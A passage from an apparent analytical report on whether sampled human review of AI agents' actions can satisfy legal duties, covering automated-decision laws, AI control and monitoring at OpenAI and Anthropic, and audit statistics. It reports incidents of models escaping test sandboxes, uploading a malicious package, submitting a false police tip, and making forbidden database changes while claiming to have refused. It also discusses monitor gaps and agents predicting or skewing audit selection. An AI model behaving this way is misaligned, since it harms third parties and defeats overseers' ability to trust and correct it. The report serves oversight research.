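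The lender in OQ's case would have had difficulty meeting this standard, because an American lender that buys a score must also obtain the reasons for it.

None of this requires a person to read the application. Software can refuse a loan, identify the factors that lowered the score and send the notice within seconds. The lender must still explain every refusal, but it needs people only to check a sample of the notices against the model's calculations. If the lender can extract accurate reasons from its model, the volume of decisions is a much smaller obstacle than it is for medical refusals.

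The federal Act gives the applicant no right to have a human reconsider the refusal. Colorado's law adds that right for covered tools, to the extent commercially reasonable, and also lets the applicant correct inaccurate data. A lender there can use its federal notice to comply with both laws, but only if the notice also contains what Colorado requires.

### Tax penalties and the exemption for automatic calculation

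Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code is unusually explicit in requiring approval of each decision. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may not assess a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined it, or a designated higher official, has "personally approved" that determination in writing. Congress added this requirement in 1998, partly because of concern that examiners were threatening penalties to gain leverage in negotiations.

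Courts have enforced the requirement case by case. In *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), a federal appeals court threw out a penalty because the IRS had not shown that a supervisor approved it in time. Evidence that supervisors approved most penalties, or that most penalties were correct, would not have proved that a supervisor approved this one in time.

The same section exempts several common penalties, such as those for filing or paying late, and "any other penalty automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court applied the exemption to a penalty for a substantial understatement of tax. An IRS program had determined the penalty without a human examiner, so no supervisor had to approve it. Under Treasury regulations of December 2024, the exemption no longer applies if the taxpayer challenges the proposed penalty and an IRS employee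 considers the response before assessment.

Congress exempted penalties that computers produce in bulk from one of the strictest approval requirements in American law. It evidently did not think that every official decision against a person needs a human signature, and supporters of sampling can take some encouragement from that.

But the reason for the exemption limits its scope. A supervisor's approval guards against an examiner's misuse of discretion. Comparing an understatement with a fixed threshold and then applying a fixed percentage involves no discretion, and anyone can repeat the calculation. An AI agent that decides whether a taxpayer was negligent, or whether an insurance claim looks fraudulent, has to weigh evidence, and two runs of the same agent may reach different answers.

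It is unclear whether such an agent's penalty would be "automatically calculated through electronic means". "Calculated" suggests arithmetic, but "through electronic means" could describe almost any software. A broad reading would oddly let the IRS avoid the approval requirement by removing its examiners from judgments that currently need a supervisor's signature. By contrast, the restrictions in Article 22 of the GDPR begin to apply when a company removes the human.

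The exemption therefore supports separating an agent's actions by type more than it supports sampling all of them. The insurer could reasonably let software handle payments that follow from a fixed formula and have a person approve refusals for suspected fraud. When Congress removed the approval requirement for automatic penalties, it left taxpayers to challenge the ones they thought were wrong and did not require sampling instead.

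### Reviewers, reasons and appeals

The requirements for a human reviewer all concern decisions against someone, and reviewing only a sample cannot satisfy any of them. Software can give reasons in every case, and people can check a sample of those reasons for accuracy. Appeals require people only for the cases that someone contests, but a company cannot choose those cases at random.

| Rule | Human reviewer before the decision | Reasons or information | Appeal to a human |
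|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947, discipline and dismissal | Yes, if the employer relies primarily on the system | Notice of the system's role; description of the employee's data on request | None |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | Description of the decision and the tool's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
| California privacy regulations | No, but decisions with human involvement fall outside the rules | Yes, under a right of access | Yes, unless the business offers an opt-out or an exception applies |
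| California SB 1120, medical necessity | Yes, a licensed professional | Yes, under related California law | Yes, under related California law |
| Medicare Advantage, medical necessity | Yes, for each expected refusal | Yes | Yes, including independent review |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No | Yes, the specific principal reasons | None |
| Internal Revenue Code section 6751 | Yes, unless software calculates the penalty automatically | Name, legal basis and calculation of the penalty | None in this section; other tax law provides appeals |

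## How are the actions of AI agents checked today?

Companies that develop AI agents check the agents' actions mainly with other software, and people read the small share that the software flags. This method comes from safety research and has little connection to the laws on automated decisions.

### The arrangement in AI control research

AI control is a branch of safety research on how to use an AI model safely even if the model is working against the people who run it. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues set out the approach in *AI Control* (2023). They assume that trustworthy human reviewers are scarce, so the practical question is how to use a fixed amount of review time.

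In their general form, these proposals use an automated monitor to score every action for how suspicious it looks. People then read the highest-scoring actions, plus some chosen at random from the rest. The insurer's staff, who can read 10,000 of their agent's 1,000,000 actions a month, might read the 9,000 with the highest scores and a random 1,000 of the others. The random sample is included because a monitor gives low scores to harmful actions it fails to recognise, and staff who read only high-scoring actions would never see them.

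With a fixed budget, no score guarantees that a person will review an action. If the agent's workload doubles and the staff does not grow, reviewers will leave unread some actions they would have read in a quieter month. Whether anyone reads a particular refused customer's file then depends partly on how suspicious the other files look. This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but it would be an odd way to carry out a duty owed to each customer. The Medicare Advantage rule also uses a trigger, but under that rule a professional reviews every expected refusal on medical grounds, however many there are.

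### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response. They are, in order, activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state as it works; an AI reviewer; an agent that investigates; and a further automated investigation. A person therefore decides what to do about a case only after software has examined it.

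The system covers OpenAI's internal use of its models. The company now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. It also audits current internal traffic and tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Like the random samples in control proposals, these tests can reveal harmful behavior that the monitors failed to flag.

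Monitoring speed matters as much as coverage. The earlier monitor built on GPT-5.4 had reviewed tens of millions of agent runs by March 2026 and raised its flags within 30 minutes, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. That is fast enough to interrupt an agent during a day-long task, but too slow to stop it from sending an email.

OpenAI has extended its monitoring to customers. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI monitors all external use in which the model calls tools. The company relies mainly on training the model to behave as intended and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also describes safeguards such as sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, and software that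 blocks certain behavior.

OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That is expensive at OpenAI's scale, but having people review everything would cost far more.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, describes an outside test that found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July 2026. A similar exercise at Anthropic, which METR (2026) reported in March, also found vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

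### Monitoring at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company uses to detect when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a testing environment, or unexpectedly gains access to the internet. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

Anthropic's classifier makes the urgent decision and a person reviews it afterwards, whereas laws such as California's SB 947 require a person's approval first. Letting the software act first makes sense for a suspected escape, because stopping a test by mistake does little harm, and none to anyone outside the company.

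Anthropic also searches old transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during security exercises. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic judged the actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to hide evidence.

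Only software could do a search that large. At one minute per transcript, reading all 481 million would take about 4,500 people a working year. Reading a 1% sample would still have taken 45 people a year, with a 99% chance of missing any given run. The search came after the attacks, though, so it could help Anthropic notify the affected parties but could not protect them.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

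In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Detecting and reporting it took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip ended up marked as spam.

Anthropic disclosed a wider group of such actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. That seems fair for the tip, but only because it was labeled as spam. If detectives had believed it, they could have questioned an innocent person within days.

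A person who had to approve every action would have been shown the form before Claude sent it. To stop it, they would have had to notice that the website was real and the information was invented, which is easy to miss among hundreds of similar requests.

This would have been easier if Anthropic had set a fixed rule, such as requiring approval whenever an agent submits anything to a government website. Software can recognise a police department's web address much more reliably than it can recognise a lie, and the reviewer would have had only a few requests to consider. But someone has to think of such a rule in advance, and a false tip to the police is not an obvious risk to plan for.

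It is less clear whether Anthropic's real-time classifier would have helped. It checks for escapes and unexpected internet access, but some of Anthropic's evaluations deliberately included live internet access. An agent that uses that access to fill in a public web form may not match either pattern.

A monitor that raises flags within half an hour could not have prevented the tip, but if it had given the action a high score, Anthropic could have phoned the police the same afternoon. The monitor would shorten only the time taken to find the tip. The two months also include the time taken to report it, which could still be long.

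Random sampling would have done worst. At an audit rate of 1%, there is a 99% chance that nobody would ever have read this action. If an auditor had read it in a monthly review, the tip could already have been several weeks old. The best argument for sampling is that Claude took other unintended actions on real websites, which gave an auditor more than one chance to discover the problem. The auditor could then have searched the full log for similar cases. That would still have depended on luck, and on Anthropic having kept the whole log.

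Anthropic could not have relied on complaints either. If a tip goes to spam, the police have no reason to complain, and a person falsely accused in a tip may never learn that it exists. The GDPR and Colorado's law both provide for review on request, but this works only if the affected person knows that something has happened.

Besides improving its checks, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents this kind of harm whether or not anyone reads the logs. The insurer can't cut off its agent's access in the same way, because the agent has to write to customers.

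### What regulators ask of agents

The ICO ran a call for evidence on AI agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026. It had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about agents that had reportedly bypassed protections, according to The Next Web's *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents* (2026). Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

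In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo (2026) counts 30 requests for evidence in the ICO's call. Eight concern transparency and five concern automated decisions. The ICO asks how organisations keep logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions and reveal tampering. It also asks about audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data, and how logging can support lawful decisions that an agent makes in several stages.

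The question about stages matters for the insurer because a log of only the refusal letter would leave out the fraud score behind it. These requests all concern the record. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions is more useful on the separate question of how much of the record a person should read.

The ICO's call creates no new duties. Heaton (2026) explains in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO will use the answers in new guidance and in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Heaton, who advises businesses on technology, recommends that a human approve any decision about money, jobs or access to a service until businesses are confident in the rest of their controls. This recommendation is simpler than British law and in places stricter.

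Singapore has been more specific about which actions need approval. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent must wait for human approval. It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a checkpoint, for example when an agent opens a database outside its area of work. Users may also set their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases.

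Checkpoints are triggered review with most of the triggers set in advance. A payment limit stays the same when the agent takes more actions, so every payment above the limit waits for a person to review it. In a control proposal that sends the highest-scoring actions to review, the cutoff shifts as the number of actions grows.

The number of approvals can therefore exceed what staff can handle. If 0.8% of the insurer's actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's study, staff would have 8,000 approvals a month, just within their capacity. But the authority also counts sending communications as irreversible, and the insurer handles 25,000 claims a month, so even one letter per claim would mean 25,000 letters to approve. The insurer would have to choose which letters matter enough to need approval. Refusals are the obvious candidates because there are only 2,000 of them, but staff would still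 have to read the claim behind each letter.

### Serious harm and ordinary mistakes

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor AI agents to prevent rare, serious harm. OpenAI says its monitoring is meant to detect misalignment and unauthorized behavior so that responders can intervene before an incident escalates. Neither company presents its monitoring as a way to justify each decision to the person it affects.

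Suppose the insurer's agent misreads a surgeon's letter and refuses a valid claim. It has used the right tools, stayed within its permissions and followed its instructions as well as it could. A monitor designed to detect deception or sabotage is unlikely to give the refusal a high suspicion score, because refusing claims is part of the agent's job. If a reviewer does see the refusal, they will check whether the agent was misbehaving, and may close the case without checking whether the claimant was entitled to the money.

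An insurer could instead have its monitor, for example, compare every refusal with the medical file and the terms of the policy. This might catch many wrong refusals, probably more than a 1% random sample would. Claimants would still need reasons they can understand and a way to have a person reconsider the decision. The insurer would have to set up both separately, because monitoring produces alerts for its own staff.

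The developers had little reason to build such things for their internal systems, because much of their agents' work is writing code and running experiments, and a change to a test program doesn't decide anyone's claim. The mismatch with the law appears when a business uses the same arrangement for decisions about people. The business might then learn within half an hour that its agent had sent medical files to a stranger, but never learn about the misread letter unless the claimant objected.

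## What can a random sample prove about rare harmful actions?

A random sample can catch a harmful action that a monitor misses, such as misreading a surgeon's letter, but in any given month it probably won't. If the insurer audits 1% of its agent's actions and 20 of that month's actions are harmful, its staff have an 18% chance of reading at least one of the 20. If they find no harmful actions in the sample, they can say with 95% confidence only that the agent took no more than about 300 that month.

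### The chance of finding at least one

Suppose a share p of an agent's actions is harmful and an auditor reads n actions chosen at random. Each action has a 1 − p chance of being harmless, so the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The detection probability, which is the chance that the sample includes at least one harmful action, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the insurer, p is 20 in 1,000,000 and n is 10,000. The chance that the sample includes no harmful actions is 0.99998^10,000, or about 82%, so the detection probability is about 18%.

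If staff read a random share f of the log, they miss any given harmful action with probability 1 − f and all K of them with a probability of about (1 − f)^K. The probability that they detect at least one is therefore about 1 − (1 − f)^K, which again gives 18% for 20 harmful actions and a 1% sample. The formula is approximate because staff don't read the same action twice, but the difference is negligible in a log of a million actions.

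The table applies this formula to several cases, assuming that staff recognise every harmful action they read.

| Harmful actions in the log | 1% read | 5% read | 14% read | 50% read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 14% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 53% | 97% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20 harmful actions, the insurer would have to read about 14% of the log. That is 140,000 actions a month, fourteen times what its staff can read. If only one action were harmful, the insurer would have to read 95% of the log for the same chance of finding it.

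Auditing for longer helps somewhat. If the agent takes 20 harmful actions every month, a 1% audit has a 91% chance of finding at least one within a year, and the first find comes after about five and a half months on average. By the end of the year, the staff have read two or three of the agent's 240 harmful actions. Unless one of those finds leads to a search of the whole log, the audit does not help the customers harmed by the rest.

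### What a clean sample leaves open

Most months the insurer's sample will be clean, meaning it contains no harmful actions. A clean sample of n actions puts an upper bound on the harm rate p. The usual 95% confidence bound is the rate at which a sample would have a 5% chance of being clean, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of a clean sample would be less than 5%.

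Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to doctors for samples of more than 30, because surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but can't conclude that the rate is zero.

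The insurer's 10,000 checks found no harmful actions, which gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, or about 300 harmful actions a month. The true number in the example is 20, so the bound is correct, but it would also be correct if the true number were 200.

To show that the rate of harmful actions is below one in a million, the insurer would need to check about 3 million actions and find none harmful. At 10,000 checks a month, this would take 25 years, and a single harmful action in the sample would increase the number required.

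This figure concerns the agent's underlying tendency to cause harm, which matters when deciding whether to keep using it. It is easier to limit the possible number of harmful actions in one finished month, because the log contains a fixed number of actions. If staff read a random half of the log and find no harmful actions, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the month contained at most four. If they read the whole log without mistakes, they know the exact number. *Missing data as data* gives a similar example from crime surveys, in which no reported burglaries among 99% of a population is much better evidence than none among 10%.

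### Exact bounds and estimates

The rule of three approximates an exact formula. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the upper bound after n clean trials as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error, such as 0.05. For the insurer's 10,000 checks, the two formulas give nearly the same bound. After 10 clean checks, the rule of three gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%.

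The exact formula also works at other confidence levels. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fresh AI agents could match a research result without the measurements from the original run. None of 96 attempts succeeded, so the upper bound on the success rate was 4.68% at 99% confidence. If the true rate had been 1%, there would have been a 38% chance of no successes in 96 attempts.

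When a sample does contain harmful actions, auditors can use the Clopper–Pearson method, of which this formula is a special case. Its upper bound is the harm rate at which a count this low or lower would occur only 5% of the time. If the insurer's staff find one harmful action in 10,000, extrapolation gives an estimate of 100 a month, with an upper bound of about 474 and a corresponding lower bound of about 5. Extrapolation can't give the true figure of 20, because a sample this size only allows estimates of 0, 100, 200 and so on.

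Treating an upper bound as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect drug companies to apply the rule of three when a side effect has never appeared in their trials. This can give a side effect a higher official frequency than its true one. Similarly, an insurer that hired enough staff to compensate an upper bound of 300 wronged customers a month would have far more staff than it needed.

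*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) objects more generally that cautious 95% bounds may backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends being "candid" and combining the sample with everything else that is known. If the insurer had earlier evidence equivalent to 90,000 clean checks, its bound would fall from 300 a month to about 30.

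This is reasonable advice for the insurer's own planning, but it is less suitable for convincing a regulator, because the insurer chooses the earlier evidence and has an interest in judging it generously. A regulator can check 10,000 files much more easily than it can check whether the insurer's confidence in its software is justified.

### Common faults and rare ones

Sampling works far better for common faults than for rare ones. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that auditors question AI developers' staff about randomly chosen pieces of AI-produced work to test whether the staff understand it. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that at low failure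 rates auditors need other clues about where to look.

These numbers don't depend on how much work there is to audit. Seventeen audits are as informative for a company with a million pieces of work as for one with a thousand, if the failure rate is the same. If the insurer's agent leaves the reasons out of 5% of refusal letters, staff would almost certainly discover the fault by reading 90 letters, which they could do in a day or two. But they would learn almost nothing from those letters about a fault that affects one letter in 50,000.

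In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far the result of an AI safety test should change someone's mind. The same calculation applies to any random sample. Suppose a manager at the insurer thinks that 10 and 20 harmful actions a month are equally likely. If a random sample of 10,000 actions contains no harmful ones, the manager should raise the probability of 10 a month to only about 52%. If it contains exactly one, the manager should raise the probability of 20 a month to about 64%.

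For common harms, a clean sample can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur finds that with 520 test prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a failure. An insurer with 299 clean checks has good evidence, at 95% confidence, that its agent causes harm in fewer than 1% of cases, which is useful to know for many purposes.

Auditors can also improve their odds of finding harmful actions by choosing which part of the log to sample. Suppose 12 of the 20 harmful actions are wrongful refusals, each in a different claim. A 1% sample of all claims has an 11% chance of including at least one of them. With the same effort, the auditors could read 250 of the 2,000 refused claims (12.5%) from start to finish, which raises the chance to 80%. They can extrapolate to all refusals because the sample is still random within that group, but they learn nothing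 about the other eight harmful actions, such as a medical report sent to the wrong address.

### Mistakes by the auditors

The calculations so far assume that auditors recognise every harmful action they read, but real reviewers miss some. If reviewers recognise 70% of the harmful actions in a 1% sample, each harmful action has only a 0.7% chance of being both sampled and noticed, and the insurer's detection probability falls from 18% to 13%.

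The upper bound rises for the same reason. Ten thousand imperfect checks give as much evidence as 7,000 perfect ones, so even if the staff find nothing harmful in the sample, there could be up to about 430 harmful actions a month. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20 harmful actions, the staff must read 20% of the log instead of 14%. If there is only one harmful action, they can't reach 95%, because they would have a 30% chance of missing it even if they read the whole log.

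Medical researchers face the same difficulty with side effects. When a trial reports none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. Readers of an audit report likewise need to know both how many files the auditors read and how thoroughly they checked them.

Sensitivity also depends on which records the auditor reads. Khurdi (2026, *No Task Fails Every Time*) tested nine AI models on office tasks and compared the database before and after each run. Models in one family made a forbidden change while declaring that they had refused. An auditor who read only the transcripts would have counted those runs as safe. Such an auditor's sensitivity to this kind of harm would be close to zero at any audit rate, and a larger sample would only increase the auditor's confidence in the wrong answer.

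The insurer's staff should therefore compare the agent's messages with what changed in the payment system. They can also estimate their own sensitivity by mixing known harmful cases into the files and counting how many they notice. That estimate would replace the assumed 70%.

### Harmful actions that occur together

The formulas also assume that harmful actions are spread across the units that auditors sample. But an agent works in sessions, such as handling one claim, and one early mistake can cause many later ones. For example, it might open the wrong address list and then send 20 letters to strangers.

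If all 20 harmful actions fall in one session and the auditors sample whole sessions at 1%, the chance of finding any of them is 1%. If they fall in four sessions, it is about 4%. Sampling individual actions would keep the chance at 18%, but an auditor who sees only a single letter might not be able to tell that the address was wrong.

Clustering also weakens a clean result. An auditor who reads 1% of the insurer's 25,000 monthly claims reads 250 claims containing 10,000 actions, and the rule of three applies to the claims, not the actions. Even if none of the 250 shows harm, up to 1.2% of all the month's claims, or about 300, could still involve it. At worst, all 40 actions in each of those 300 claims would be harmful, for a total of 12,000, though this is very unlikely.

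Khurdi provides some evidence of how strongly damage clusters in practice, reporting an intraclass correlation of 0.212 across 100 combinations of models and tasks. This measure is 0 if damage is no more concentrated in some combinations than chance would produce, and 1 if each combination either always or never leads to damage. Some combinations were therefore riskier than others, but damage remained quite unpredictable from one run to the next.

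Auditors can't rely on a single example of each type of task. No combination of model and task in Khurdi's main test caused damage on every run. In the development data, a single run of a combination known to cause damage caused none 80% of the time. The most capable model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. An insurer that reads one hospital claim, one dental claim and one travel claim each month could easily conclude that all three types are safe.

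When a harm requires several steps to succeed in a row, the risk of the whole sequence can differ greatly from the success rate of each step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that split a dangerous task into stages and start the agent at each stage separately. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results support the same 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

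A shared hidden cause can make a harmful combination of steps more likely. If two steps each succeed 1% of the time, independently of each other, both succeed in 1 case in 10,000. If both depend on the same hidden condition, such as a misconfigured password that gives the agent access to everything, both succeed in 1 case in 100. A sample that measures each step separately gives the same result in both situations.

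### Auditing continuously

The exact bounds assume that auditors decide the sample size in advance and calculate the result once. But auditors of a working agent will want to check the results every month or even every day, and to read more actions if they see something worrying. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a study of evaluating game-playing agents, notes that an ordinary confidence interval isn't valid when people look at the results repeatedly and then decide when to stop. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test after every new observation will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

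Anytime-valid methods let an auditor stop checking at any point and still have a valid result. Their main tool is the confidence sequence, a series of intervals that the auditor updates after every check. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true rate. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967 and also describes versions for sampling from a fixed set of records without repetition, as the insurer does when it audits a finished log.

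One such method treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the auditor wants to disprove the claim that the agent takes at least 300 harmful actions per million. The auditor starts with 1 euro and bets before each check that the action will be harmless, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 300 per million. If the claim is true, the auditor can't expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 euros to 1 in 20. An auditor who reaches 20 euros can therefore reject the claim at 95% confidence, however often they looked at the results along the way.

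If the auditor bets all the money each time, each clean check increases it by about 0.03%. Reaching 20 euros takes about 10,000 clean checks, the same number as under the rule of three. Looking at the results repeatedly therefore requires no extra checks while the record stays clean. But the first harmful action leaves the auditor with no money to continue.

A more careful auditor bets as if the true rate were 150 per million. A harmful action then only halves the auditor's money, but each clean check adds about half as much as before. The auditor needs about 20,000 clean checks to reach 20 euros, plus about 4,600 more for every harmful action found. For the insurer, this means two months of reading instead of one, but the audit can continue after finding a harmful action.

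Zhou and colleagues use more elaborate bets to look for groups of cases in which an AI system performs badly, and they sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations, though no method could do that for a harm as rare as the insurer's. They also warn that passing an audit in which the auditor chooses the cases means little if the auditor is bad at finding failures. The guarantee from random sampling doesn't depend on the auditor's skill in choosing cases.

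An auditor can give some actions a higher chance of selection than others. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), an automated score and past results can both influence whether a case goes to a human. The method corrects for the unequal chances by weighting the selected cases, so one with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as 10 cases and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses the ratings of several AI judges to vary the chance of a human audit around a target rate. The correction works only if the auditor knows each case's chance of selection and none of them is zero.

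Auditors may also worry about kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) provides an upper bound, valid no matter when testing stops, on the chance of a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing estimate, which is older and simpler, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of checks. If the insurer's staff read 250 claims and find five kinds of failure that occur once each, they should expect about 2% of the unread claims to contain a new kind. The estimate covers only failures that the staff recognise.

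### Choosing the sample

All these guarantees require random selection, which an insurer might leave to the agent itself. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this by telling four AI models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, choosing at random and regardless of content. Each request had a long identification number.

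GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, selected 9 of 1,008 requests, very close to the target, but it chose mainly by each request's identification number. In a second batch of 1,008, it selected 17 of the 18 requests whose numbers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range and none of the other 990. A customer who knew this rule and could influence the number could have avoided review.

The other three models selected too few. In the first batch, Gemini 3.8 Flash selected none, Claude Sonnet 5 selected two and GPT-6 Luna selected four.

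Many companies use identification numbers that begin with the date and time. Given such numbers from a single day, GPT-6 Sol selected 37 of 48 requests when told to choose 1% and none when told to choose 0.5%. If the insurer numbered its claims this way, its agent might send most of a day's work to the auditors or none of it.

Better instructions did not solve the problem. When Ezaki and colleagues told the models not to use the identification number or any other part of the request, the models selected nothing. Supplying a random number with each request worked, and all four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. All four also selected all six requests that were due for review, but six requests are limited evidence about rare selections.

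The insurer's safest option is to have a separate program draw the sample from the full log. This is easy and cheap, and it means the agent can't influence which of its actions people read. An outside auditor should check how that program works as well as the results, because a correct audit rate doesn't prove that the selection was random.

The estimate also holds only if the system cannot predict which of its actions will be audited, as Zhu, Zuo and Sun show in *Blindfold* (2026).

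### Changes in the agent

An insurer whose monthly samples contain no harmful actions will want to combine the months. Twelve samples make 120,000 checks, which lowers the upper bound from 300 harmful actions a month to 25. This is the most practical way to get a useful bound with a small staff, but the bound holds only if the agent behaves the same way all year.

That is hard to guarantee. The developer may release a new model, the insurer may rewrite its instructions, or a storm may bring in thousands of claims of a kind the agent has rarely handled. If the developer replaced the model at the end of September, only the 30,000 checks since then apply to the new one, and the bound rises to 100 a month. An agent's behavior can also change without any update if it keeps notes from earlier work. The guarantee in Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' work holds only if the agent's chance of success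 at each stage stays below the tested level after every possible history, including anything the agent has stored in memory. Their tests don't check whether this is true.

Changes in an agent's behavior matter less when describing the past. A random sample of March's log supports conclusions about March even if the agent's behavior changed halfway through the month, because the sample is drawn from everything the agent did. Finding out when the change happened requires more detailed analysis, and the sample provides little evidence about April if the change continues. Judging whether last month's decisions were generally sound therefore requires fewer assumptions than deciding whether to let the agent continue.

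Auditing real actions has an advantage over testing an agent before release. Kaur notes that a test supports a claim about real use only if the test cases resemble real use. A sample from the insurer's own log automatically meets this condition for the period it covers.

### Audits as a deterrent

An audit that rarely catches anyone can still change behavior. Tax offices audit a small share of returns partly so that people will fill in the rest honestly, knowing they might be audited. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes as one where an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone obeys rules that they have an incentive to break. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control analysis in the 1960s and lists auditing and insurance among its later uses.

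Suppose a human claims handler can gain 1,000 euros by approving a friend's false claim, but would lose the equivalent of 150,000 euros in salary and fines if caught. If auditors check 1% of the files and notice every false claim in them, the handler has a 99% chance of gaining 1,000 euros and a 1% chance of losing 150,000 euros. On average, the handler would lose 510 euros, so one who weighs only the money stays honest even though auditors never read 99% of the files.

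In general, the audit rate must exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Here that is about 0.7%. If the handler risked losing only 1,000 euros, the insurer would have to read more than half of all files, and with no penalty it would have to read every file.

Someone who can predict inspections can cheat when the inspector is elsewhere. *Recursive Inspection Games* analyses games in which both sides therefore act at random while inspections remain. The inspector does better by committing to a strategy that the other side knows, and the other side then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. An employer can similarly announce its audit rate but keep secret which actions it will check.

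In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) writes that an inspector aims first to deter violations and second to detect any that still occur as surely and as soon as possible. By this standard, auditing 1% of people's actions can succeed by deterring violations, even though it detects few of those that occur.

This is much less certain to work with AI agents, which have no salary to lose or friends to favor. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the inspection game to two AI models, one that solves problems and one that audits the answers. In their work, a penalty is a training update that makes the punished behavior less likely. They state that the model need not think about rewards.

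In their model, higher penalties can also fail to reduce the share of bad answers. The auditor has no reason to audit a solver that always behaves well, but a solver that is never audited gains by giving bad answers, so in equilibrium the auditor checks some answers and the solver gives some bad ones. Doubling the gap between the reward for a good answer and the penalty for a bad one then halves the audit rate. The share of bad answers stays the same because it depends only on the auditor's own costs and rewards. An insurer can avoid this by publicly committing to an audit rate in advance.

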